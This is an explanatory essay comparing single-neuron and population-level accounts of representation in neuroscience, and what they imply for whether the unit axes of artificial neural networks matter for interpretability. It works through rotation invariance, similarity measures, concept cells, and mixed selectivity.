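# Single neurons or population subspaces: what the dispute in neuroscience implies for interpreting neural networks

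## What it means for a basis to matter

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about the level at which to explain what a brain represents. Some start from the single neuron and infer its role from the stimuli, memories or movements that make it fire. Others hold that the information lies in patterns of activity across many neurons, where the response of any one cell may mean little on its own. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained artificial neural network computes from its internal activity, face the same choice. They can study a network's units one at a time, search for meaningful combinations of units, or describe larger geometric shapes in the activity of a whole layer.

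The choice affects what a study can find. If the units are an arbitrary way of dividing up the activity, studying single units recovers nothing that studying random mixtures of them would not, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Otherwise, a method that ignores the units discards real structure. Much of the dispute is about what "arbitrary" means, which takes a little geometry to explain.

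### Patterns as points

From here on, a unit is either one recorded neuron or one coordinate of a layer in an artificial network. If one neuron fires at 3 spikes per second and another is silent, their activity is the point (3, 0) on a plane with one axis per neuron. The activity of a thousand neurons is a point in a space with a thousand axes. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) call the list of firing rates that defines such a point the population state, and they track its movement through the space during a task. A layer in an artificial network likewise gives a point for every input. The native basis is the coordinate system with one axis per unit.

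A direction in this space is a set of weights, one per unit. The axis of a single unit is the direction with all its weight on that unit, but most directions mix many units. A readout recovers a variable by multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results, written w·x for weights w and activity x. Another brain area, the next layer of a network or an experimenter's decoder may compute this sum. Several directions span a subspace, which is a flat region, such as a plane, with fewer dimensions than there are units.

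A manifold is the set of activity patterns that a system produces, and it may curve. Bayones and colleagues object to using "subspace" and "manifold" interchangeably. Principal component analysis, the usual tool for finding the few directions along which activity varies most, returns a subspace for almost any recording. They reserve "manifold" for a shape that recurs across sessions or animals, has structure that a flat projection misses, and has been shown to constrain what the population does. One of their examples is the ring formed by activity that holds a remembered location.

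### What rotation leaves alone

A rotation, in the sense that matters here, is an orthogonal change of coordinates. It turns the whole cloud of points relative to the axes and keeps every distance and angle between points. In matrix form it is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity, and a readout comes through it untouched as long as its weights turn too:

(Qw)·(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = w·x

A linear readout with weights (1, 0) uses the activity of only one unit, and applied to the pattern (3, 0) it gives 3. If the weights and the pattern are both rotated by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (2.12, 2.12), and the readout is still 3, though it now draws equally on both units. So a linear decoder that recovers a monkey's choice in 90% of trials could do exactly as well on a rotated copy of the data if its weights were rotated too. Its success shows that the neural activity contains information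 about the choice. People on both sides have sometimes also treated that success as evidence about whether the single neuron is the right unit of description, which it is not.

Changing the basis of a layer can leave a whole network's function unchanged. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which computes W₂W₁x. If any orthogonal matrix O rotates the middle layer and the next layer undoes the rotation, the output is W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. A unit in the middle layer could therefore respond to almost anything while the network's output stayed the same.

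### What a unit-by-unit operation changes

Real networks have nonlinearities, most of which act on each unit separately. The most common textbook example is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The examples below show its effect on three patterns, in the native axes and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Pattern | ReLU in native axes | Rotated by 45° | Rotated, then ReLU |
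|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2.12, 2.12) | (0, 2.12) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−0.71, 2.12) | (0, 2.12) |

The patterns (3, 0) and (0, 3) start 4.24 apart. Rotation preserves that distance, but the ReLU then reduces it to 2.12. The patterns (0, 3) and (1, 2) are distinct before the ReLU in either set of axes, but in the rotated axes the ReLU maps them to the same point, so no later stage can separate them. The geometry before the ReLU is the same in both cases except for its orientation relative to the units, so an operation applied unit by unit can make the axes matter.

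*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) identifies which invertible linear changes before a nonlinearity have an equivalent linear change after it, one that a later layer could absorb. With no nonlinearity, every invertible linear change qualifies. With a ReLU, only reorderings of the units and rescalings of each unit by a positive factor qualify. With probability 1, a random rotation before the ReLU has no linear correction after it that works for all inputs.

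Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a related result about pairs of networks. A ReLU puts a kink in a unit's response where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot smooth that kink away. If two networks' activity agrees up to such a map (plus a constant shift) both before and after the ReLU, the units that produce the kinks have to match one to one. This holds only if the unit's input crosses zero during the task and the next layer uses its output. The three patterns in the table's native column don't meet this condition. They contain no negative numbers, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and on this evidence alone neither axis is special.

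Biological neurons respond somewhat like ReLUs, since they cannot fire at a negative rate. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, think it plausible that such responses give brains preferred axes too. They base this hypothesis on experiments with artificial networks.

### Four claims that go by one name

People who say that units matter may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often cited to support another.

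The claim that a basis matters may mean that independent systems, such as two brains or two networks trained from different random starting points, end up with the same axes. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, a test has to pair them across systems before comparing them. It can show that a unit recurs without anyone knowing what the unit represents. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used an algorithm to match neurons one to one across separately trained networks.

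A claim about content, by contrast, needs a list of features to look for. In this sense, an axis matters because it lines up with a feature that a person can name, such as the orientation of an edge, the grammatical number of a noun, or the sentiment of a review. de Varda and colleagues rightly insist on separating content from recurrence, because a unit could appear in every network without matching any feature that people have a word for.

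A basis can also matter causally. In language models, the single-unit tradition tests whether a unit contributes to a particular computation by ablating it, usually by fixing its activity at zero or at its average, and seeing what the model can no longer do. The relevant evidence is damage to one ability that spares the others. Even so, such damage is only weak evidence that the native basis matters unless researchers also ablate comparable rotated directions and find that the damage is less specific.

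The last claim is about architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in a layer's design, typically its activation function, makes the unit axes different from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives a slightly more general definition, in which the activation function treats some directions differently from the rest and activity may gather around them as a result. Anyone can check this claim from the architecture before training begins. Other researchers also call axes privileged when learning favours them, whatever the architecture, and this wider sense is more useful for comparing brains with networks.

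Elhage and colleagues treat the units in convolutional image networks and in the MLP layers of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, as privileged bases. They describe word embeddings and the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, as having no privileged basis. They argue that, as in a linear network, applying any invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow changes the axes completely but leaves the model's output the same. They also warn that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

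In practice, the four claims do not always hold together. Brown and colleagues took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated its layers one after another, froze each rotated layer and retrained the layers above. Retraining could not undo the damage, which was about as bad as if the frozen layers had random weights, so the axes mattered to the network. Yet when they compared networks trained from different random starts, pairing up the units as well as they could, trained pairs matched less closely than untrained pairs at all but the narrowest widths. An architecture can therefore require a particular kind of basis without determining which one a network learns. The opposite combination is also possible. De Varda and colleagues find a small preference for the native axes across models in the residual stream, even though no unit-wise nonlinearity acts there.

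### Why a unit with many meanings can still beat a random direction

Many units respond to several apparently unrelated things. Neuroscientists call a response to a combination of task variables mixed selectivity, and interpretability researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated features polysemantic. de Varda and colleagues deny that this makes such units, and therefore the native axes, meaningless, and a made-up case shows why.

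A layer of 100 units might store 100 independent features of equal strength along perpendicular directions. If one unit responds equally to three of these features and to nothing else, its correlation with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58. A random direction responds a little to all 100 features, and its typical correlation with any one of them is 1/√100, or 0.1. The squared correlations add up to 1 in both cases, and the unit's correlations are higher because that total is divided among three features instead of 100.

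A single random direction is a weak comparison, because an experimenter looking for a feature would choose the best unit available. But even the best of 100 randomly rotated axes would typically reach only about 0.27 for a given feature. A unit loses its advantage when it responds about equally to everything, so axes can still matter when units are polysemantic to a lesser degree. This example is simpler than real networks, which may store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles (superposition). It still shows that counting the things a unit responds to cannot establish whether the basis matters without a comparison against rotated axes.

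### Comparison methods that ignore the axes

Much of the evidence on whether two systems represent the world alike comes from methods that cannot distinguish native axes from rotated ones. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, complain that neuroscientists increasingly use methods that analyse the geometry of a population and ignore the tuning of its neurons, meaning how each neuron's response varies with the stimulus. The tuning of all the units determines the geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry, as Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance*.

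Representational similarity analysis is the standard example of a method that ignores the basis. It measures the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli and collects these distances in a table. To compare two systems, researchers compare their tables. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so a table of Euclidean distances stays the same when the activity is rotated. Some versions instead use the correlation between patterns across units, which subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and that average depends on the axes. For example, rotating the pattern (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.12, 2.12), which doesn't vary across its two units, so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined. This dependence on the axes is a side effect of subtracting the average and hardly tests whether the axes matter.

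Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares neural representations using dot products instead of distances. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) ranks it among the most widely used measures for such comparisons. Suppose a matrix X holds the activity, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and each column is centred on zero. Linear CKA depends on X only through XXᵀ, the table of dot products between stimuli. Rotating the activity replaces X with XQ but leaves this table unchanged, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

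Linear regression, the standard method for comparing artificial networks with brains, is even less sensitive to the choice of basis. It fits each recorded neuron as a weighted sum of model units, so if someone rotates the model's units, the fit finds new weights and predicts the neuron equally well. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that the same holds for any invertible linear change of the predictors, including stretches that alter distances. Rotating the recorded neurons does not change the total variance explained either. A good regression score therefore means that weighted sums of model units can reproduce the neurons' responses, even if no single unit resembles any neuron.

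Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA into wide use for networks, wanted a measure that ignores orthogonal transformations, partly because a comparison should not depend on the arbitrary order in which a network's units are numbered. Reordering units is an orthogonal transformation, so such a measure ignores it. CKA worked well for their purpose. Across ten networks of identical design, linear CKA identified the corresponding layer in another network 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. But reorderings are a very small subset of the orthogonal transformations, and a measure can ignore them without ignoring the rest.

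The one-to-one matching distance that Khosla and Williams describe does this. A common rotation-invariant measure, the Procrustes distance, is the distance that remains after one set of patterns is rotated or reflected to bring it as close as possible to the other. One-to-one matching also minimises the distance, but only by reordering the units. For the patterns (3, 0) and (0, 3) and their copies rotated by 45 degrees, the Procrustes distance is zero, while the best reordering leaves a distance of 3.25. Their soft matching distance extends the idea to systems of different sizes by allowing a unit in one system to be partly matched to several units in the other. It doesn't require the features to be labelled, so a good match is evidence that the same features recur in both systems, but it doesn't show what those features represent.

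## Up to 2012: the single neuron as the unit, and the first population codes

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists studied one cell at a time and looked for what made it fire. They had little choice, because a microelectrode picked up the impulses of only one cell, or at most a few.

The anatomy seemed to favour this approach, because the nervous system consists of separate cells. But it doesn't follow that one neuron's activity means much by itself. Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued for separate cells in the late nineteenth century, while his rival Camillo Golgi thought the nervous system was one continuous network. Electron microscopes settled the matter in the 1950s by showing the gaps between neurons. Cajal's view is the original neuron doctrine, and nobody in the present dispute doubts it.

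David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel supplied the best early evidence for the stronger idea, that single neurons explain what an animal perceives. They started from Stephen Kuffler's work on the retina. As Hubel recalled in his 1981 Nobel lecture, Kuffler had described cells with a centre and a surround, where light on one region excites the cell and light on the other inhibits it. In the cat's visual cortex, Hubel and Wiesel found cells that responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place, and responded less as the bar turned further from that angle. They proposed that such a cell adds up the output of several centre-surround cells lying in a row, and that later cells combine oriented lines into more complex shapes. If the hierarchy continued far enough, it would end in a cell for every familiar object. Jerome Lettvin named this hypothetical cell the grandmother cell in a story he told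 to students at MIT.

### Barlow's doctrine and sparse coding

Horace Barlow turned the approach into a theory. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in the form of five dogmas:

1. To understand the nervous system, study the interactions between cells, rather than anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
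3. Development and experience match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to regularities in what the senses take in.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow called these dogmas speculative. David Marr, who studied vision as a computational problem, objected to the first in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing, but he thought a full account of the cells would still leave out what the system is computing and why.

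The obituary *Horace Barlow* (2021) records Barlow's opposition to "pontifical" cells, single neurons that each stand for a unique object. His alternative was a small group of active cells, a college of cardinals instead of a pope. Neuroscientists now call this sparse coding, and it falls between grandmother cells and codes in which a large share of the neurons help represent everything.

With 100 neurons that are either on or off, a code that uses one neuron per item can represent 100 items, while a code that uses every possible pattern can represent 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A sparse code with exactly five neurons on at a time still has about 75 million patterns. Two random patterns from this code have 0.25 active neurons in common on average, so storing one item interferes little with another. Each neuron is on in one pattern out of 20, so finding it active rules out 95% of the patterns, although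 it takes several neurons to identify the item.

Sparseness also depends on the axes. The pattern (3, 0) has one active unit, but rotating it by 45 degrees makes both units active. Rotating a large sparse code at random would make nearly every coordinate active for nearly every stimulus. So the claim that the brain uses a sparse code is a claim about its native basis, even if no neuron stands for just one thing.

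In Husbands, *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, conducted in 2006, Barlow said that his 1972 paper had held up reasonably well, but that he had probably stuck with an extreme version of sparse coding for too long. Recordings from awake monkeys changed his mind, especially those from MT, a motion-sensitive area where neurons fire at high rates much of the time.

### Adding up broadly tuned cells

The motor cortex was harder still to fit into Barlow's picture. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to hold down a central button and then push whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The targets lay 12.5 cm from the centre, spread through three-dimensional space. The researchers recorded 282 cells in the arm area, with eight repetitions of each movement for most of them. For 224 of the cells, a simple rule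 described the firing rate d during a movement M:

d(M) = b + k cos θ

Here b is the cell's baseline, k is the strength of its tuning, and θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. The cell fires fastest for movements in that direction, and its rate falls gradually to a minimum for movements in the opposite direction. One cell's rate is ambiguous because every movement at the same angle from the preferred direction produces the same rate. In three dimensions, those movements form a cone.

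The population vector removes the ambiguity. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction Cᵢ, with a length equal to its firing rate minus its baseline, and the arrows are summed:

P(M) = Σ (dᵢ(M) − bᵢ) Cᵢ

Four imaginary cells in a plane are enough to show how this works. Each has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a k of 10. The arm moves in a direction 30 degrees above rightward.

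| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Rate minus baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0°) | 28.66 | 8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| Up (90°) | 25 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| Left (180°) | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| Down (270°) | 15 | −5 | (0, 5) |

The contributions add up to (17.32, 10), which points at exactly 30 degrees. The cell that prefers leftward movement is firing below its baseline, so its arrow flips to point right. The method needs evenly spread preferred directions. With three cells preferring 0, 45 and 90 degrees, a movement straight to the right would give a vector 18 degrees off.

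In the monkey, the preferred directions covered the whole range, and the population vector missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average. With 12 cells drawn at random from the 224, the average error rose to 29.7 degrees. In related experiments, the vector pointed towards the coming movement while the monkey was still waiting for permission to move.

Georgopoulos and colleagues concluded that the population is the relevant unit for many brain functions. Their claim is about how many cells it takes to recover a direction. Individual cells still matter, because computing the population vector requires first finding each neuron's preferred direction.

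The result also doesn't show that the native axes are special. A weighted sum of cosines is another cosine, so mixing cosine-tuned cells produces more cosine-tuned cells. Rotating the activity of the first two cells in the table by 45 degrees gives new axes that prefer 45 and 135 degrees and have the same k as before. Apart from their baselines, these axes look like ordinary motor cortex cells, so cosine tuning is a poor way to distinguish neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them.

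### Neurons that respond to one person

The most striking evidence for Barlow's side came from people with epilepsy. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Surgeons had placed the electrodes to find the source of the seizures. In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions, they saw three to eight different views of whatever had made a unit respond.

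One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to almost none of the other 80 pictures. Another, in a different patient, responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers can usually tell from these cells' firing which person a patient is looking at, but not which picture.

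These were a minority of the 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 of those responded across different views of the same person or thing. Only eight responded to both a person and the person's name. About two-thirds of the 993 were "multi-units", meaning the electrode had picked up several neurons whose impulses the researchers could not separate.

As a control, Quian Quiroga and colleagues compared each unit's response to one person with its response to random groups of pictures. They did not compare units with random directions, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of how that comparison would turn out. A typical session had about six responsive units, each responding on average to 2.8% of the pictures. An equal mixture of the six would respond to as many as 18% of them. Rotation would therefore make these responses visibly less selective, but would not have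 that effect on cosine-tuned cells. I think this is decent evidence that some native axes in this region correspond to things people can name.

### How many things does each cell respond to?

A session lasted about half an hour, far too short to test everything a patient might recognise. Nature News (2005) reported that the team thought its cells probably also responded to things it had not shown the patients. Martin Tovée, who had done similar work in monkeys, told the magazine that "nobody's saying that it's a grandmother cell".

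A small set of stimuli can make a distributed code look like a set of grandmother cells. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006), Collins and Jin describe a model of memory in which each person activates 5% of the neurons and no neuron represents a particular person. If an experimenter tests the model on 15 random people, about two-thirds of the neurons that respond at all will respond to exactly one of them. In the later sessions of the 2005 study, participants saw an average of 14 people or things in several views each, plus others in a single view.

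Researchers found responsive cells more often than they would if each neuron responded to just one person or thing. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to only one of them. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right one for about 1% of neurons. With 47 units recorded per session, researchers would find a responsive unit in roughly every second session, but they found about six per session.

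Collins and Jin reply that this kind of reasoning leaves out most very selective cells, because each stays silent unless its own picture is shown. They cite estimates that there may be 30 times as many silent cells as reported ones. With the made-up numbers above, that would mean nearly 1,500 cells within reach of the electrodes, about 14 of which would respond to a picture in the set.

They also object that earlier analyses, including one by the recording team, assumed a single population of equally selective cells. They find two populations in the 2005 data. Fewer than 5% of the cells belong to a distributed code, and the rest respond so rarely that together they could code for 100,000 categories or more. This answers the sampling objection to grandmother cells but doesn't show that such cells exist, and it depends heavily on the number of cells that nobody detected. Their account also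 still includes a distributed code. A brain has to be able to represent faces it has never seen, and there are far too many possible faces to give each its own neuron in advance.

Some of the remaining disagreement is over the definition of a population code. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, argues that concept cells cannot be part of a population code because each has its own meaning, and cells in a population code by definition do not. The code with five active neurons out of 100 doesn't fit that definition, since each cell is informative but several are still needed.

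### What each camp counts as an explanation

The two camps acquired names in 2021. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from neuron to neuron. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose network model stores a memory in the joint state of all its units. (The first label is a little unfair to Sherrington, who rejected pontifical cells in favour of a "million-fold democracy".)

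They can disagree about the same experiment. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift left or right together while the rest move at random, and then looks in the direction of the drift. A Sherringtonian traces the signal from motion-sensitive neurons in MT to neurons in a parietal area called LIP, which add up the evidence until their firing reaches a threshold and triggers the eye movement. The explanation consists of the cells, their connections and what each cell does to its input. A Hopfieldian points out that many individual LIP neurons show no such build-up, but their combined activity does. The Hopfieldian's explanation is a space with, say, one axis for the motion and another for the choice, together with the path that activity takes through it. The Hopfieldian turns to individual neurons afterwards, to explain how the brain produces that space.

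Sherringtonians can accept population codes as long as each cell's own properties and connections determine its role, as they do in the population vector. Hopfieldians instead treat a cell's tuning as a consequence of the space it helps to form, and they expect to find the same path through that space in a different sample of neurons. Their view is much closer to treating the units as arbitrary, though sampling different neurons is not the same as rotating the axes.

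Ebitz and Hayden (2021) argue in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* that the population is the fundamental unit of computation, a view they call the population doctrine. They count Georgopoulos among its forerunners and organise the newer work around state spaces, manifolds, coding dimensions, subspaces and dynamics. They follow the population state over time rather than one cell's firing rate. A coding dimension is a direction in state space along which activity varies with some piece of task information, and neurons with no clear tuning of their own can contribute to it.

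In one of Ebitz and Hayden's examples, from the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, the direction of the population's activity vector indicates which object a monkey is seeing, and its magnitude predicts how well the monkey will remember the object. They doubt that a single-neuron physiologist would have thought to combine cells with different preferences this way. They describe the magnitude as the sum of activity across all the neurons, but rotation can change the sum of a vector's entries without changing its length. For the vector (3, 0), both are 3, but after a 45-degree rotation the length is still 3 and the sum is 4.24. So even a whole-population measure can depend on the native axes.

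## From 2013: neurons that respond to mixtures, and the search for classes of neuron

Ebitz and Hayden's population doctrine allows for neurons with no clear tuning of their own. Earlier physiologists mostly ignored such neurons. For decades they studied one neuron at a time, "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood", as the theoretical neuroscientist Stefano Fusi says in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. In 2013, Fusi and colleagues argued that these neurons make possible some computations that clearly tuned neurons do not.

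### What a mixture adds

A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing depends on only one of the variables in a task, and mixed selectivity if it depends on more than one. A mixture is linear if the effects of the variables add up. Suppose a is 1 when a shape is red and 0 when it is black, and b is 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. A neuron whose firing rate is a + b mixes colour and shape linearly. A neuron whose firing rate is ab fires only for red circles, and this mixture is nonlinear because the effect of colour depends on the shape.

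The difference matters for a rule such as exclusive-or, where an animal should respond if the shape is red or a circle, but not both:

| Shape | a | b | Respond? | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Black circle | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of a and b can follow this rule. With weights w₁ and w₂, the two shapes that require a response score w₁ and w₂, while the other two score 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can separate them. Adding more neurons with linear mixtures doesn't help, since each is a weighted sum of a and b, perhaps plus a constant. But adding one neuron whose firing rate is the product ab is enough, because the readout a + b − 2ab then follows the rule.

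In activity space, two neurons that code a and b place the four shapes at the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to label the corners yes or no, and a straight line can separate the yes corners from the no corners in 14 of them. Adding the neuron that codes ab lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate them in all 16. A ReLU can create such a neuron from a linear mixture, because setting the negative values of a + b − 1 to zero leaves ab.

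This flexibility makes it harder to generalise, as Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. Suppose someone trains a readout of colour on circles alone, using three neurons that code a, b and ab. Black and red circles give the patterns (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The natural weights are the second pattern minus the first, (1, 0, 1). These give the circles scores of 0 and 2, so the threshold is halfway between, at 1. A red square scores exactly 1, so the readout can't classify it. Without the third neuron, the same procedure would have worked for squares too.

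A linear mixture can be just a rotated view of pure neurons. Rotating the pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, which are both mixtures. Rotation alone cannot produce the product ab from a and b, and it cannot change how many labellings a readout can produce. Four specialised neurons, one for each of the four shapes, support all 16 labellings, and so do four mixed neurons made by rotating them at random. High dimensionality is therefore compatible with either kind of neuron.

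### Monkeys that had to remember two objects

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues looked for this kind of flexibility in recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys (*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, 2013). On each trial, a monkey saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. It then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

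Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the activity by working out how many ways of sorting the conditions into two groups a linear readout could perform. There are 2²⁴ ways to label 24 conditions yes or no, or about 17 million. Neurons with only pure selectivity or linear mixtures would support a small share of these, because their activity would occupy few dimensions. The recorded activity came close to the maximum dimensionality. The researchers could also still decode every aspect of the task from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it.

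When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell. A readout could still recover the objects they had seen about as well as on correct trials, and the drop came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. This is probably the study's most suggestive result, because it connects the geometry to behaviour. But it is a correlation, and a lapse of attention might both reduce the dimensionality and cause the mistake. The analysis also relies on linear readouts, so rotating the activity would not have changed the result.

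Reviewers disagree about how much of the mixing in the brain is nonlinear. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes linear mixing as a marginal finding in recordings, but Kaufman and colleagues cite several brain areas where researchers have observed linearly mixed representations.

### How to test for classes

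Mixed neurons could still come in a few standard types. One type might combine colour with reward, and another shape with movement. Kaufman and colleagues call a population categorical if its neurons fall into such groups and category-free if they don't. They think most real populations will lie in between.

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) introduced a test for this in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. They named it PAIRS, for projection angle index of response similarity. It has five steps:

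1. Describe each neuron by a coding vector, a list of numbers for how its activity depends on the task. These may be regression weights, or scores on the main principal components of the neurons' responses.
2. Measure the angle between each neuron's vector and every other neuron's. A small angle means that two neurons respond to nearly the same mixture, even if one fires much more strongly.
3. For each neuron, average the angles to its few nearest neighbours.
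4. Draw the same number of vectors at random from a distribution without classes, find their nearest-neighbour angles, and repeat many times. This is the null distribution.
5. Compare the two sets of angles. If real neurons are closer to their neighbours than random vectors are, their responses clump together.

With 100 vectors pointing in random directions in a plane, the average angle between a vector and its nearest neighbour is 1.8 degrees. If they fell into four clumps, each 10 degrees wide, the average would be about 0.2 degrees.

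But vectors can crowd together without forming classes. Suppose the coding vectors form a single cloud that is three times as wide along one axis as along the other, perhaps because most neurons respond more to movement than to sound. About 80% of them will point within 45 degrees of the long axis, compared with 50% for a round cloud. PAIRS uses a round null distribution, so this stretch could produce a false positive for clumping. The elliptical version, ePAIRS, draws its random vectors from a cloud with the same covariance as the data, so it can detect clumping beyond what the stretch explains.

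### Classes in some studies and not in others

Raposo and colleagues applied PAIRS to neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. As Vaccari and colleagues describe the task, the rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and answered by choosing one of two ports. Few neurons responded only to the choice or only to whether the stimulus was visual or auditory. The coding vectors were no more clustered than random mixing would produce, yet a linear readout could recover both the choice and the stimulus type from the population.

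Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, while rats made decisions based on both perception and expected reward. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in a decision. Neurons that project to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, encoded just one of these variables.

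But groups of neurons don't always correspond to single variables. Kaufman and colleagues discuss another study of rat orbitofrontal cortex, in which clicks and flashes signaled the size and probability of rewards. The neurons again formed clear clusters, but researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster, so a neuron can belong to a class and still have mixed selectivity.

The largest of these studies in a single area also found structure. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) analysed 20,000 neurons from ALM, a part of the mouse frontal cortex that helps plan licking. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right to report it. Yang and colleagues described each neuron's activity over the whole trial with 26 numbers, and ePAIRS rejected the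 hypothesis that the responses form a continuum (p < 0.001). They then divided the neurons into 94 clusters. Other clustering methods recovered 59 of these, which contained 74% of the neurons. The same response profiles appeared in similar proportions in a separate dataset.

Stimulus, choice and action depended on largely separate groups of neurons in ALM. Neurons in the same cluster also tended to fluctuate together from trial to trial, even before each trial began, which suggests that they share inputs. Task selectivity depended more on input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, than on input from elsewhere in the cortex. These findings make it unlikely that the clustering method alone produced the groups.

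Even so, ePAIRS can give a significant result without discrete classes. For example, the preferred angles of the orientation-tuned cells that Hubel and Wiesel found could cover every orientation without gaps. The cells' coding vectors would then lie along a closed curve in a space with many more dimensions. With enough cells, each vector would have closer neighbours on that curve than random vectors would have in the wider space, and ePAIRS would detect the difference.

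### A survey of mouse cortex

These studies used different species, brain areas and tasks, so it was hard to tell why they disagreed. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, compared many areas during a single task. They used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice in the same way. An image appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drink of water. The image was on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials, and on the right 80% of the time in others.

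According to *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*, an essay about the study, *Nature* published the final version on 15 July 2026 as *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*. The final version covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 cortical regions, from about 180 recording sessions. The more detailed figures below come from the 2024 preprint, which fitted 13,733 neurons.

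Posani and colleagues used regression to predict each neuron's activity from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. For each neuron, they added up each variable's coefficients over the trial to get a coding vector of eight numbers. The regression explained 16% of the variance on average, and they left out neurons whose activity it predicted too poorly.

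Posani and colleagues then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort each region's neurons into clusters. They rated the result by its silhouette score, which is high when neurons lie close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. Since k-means finds clusters in any set of points, they compared this score with the scores of random samples from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. Some apparent clusters in the primary visual cortex also appeared in a random sample, although the real data still scored higher.

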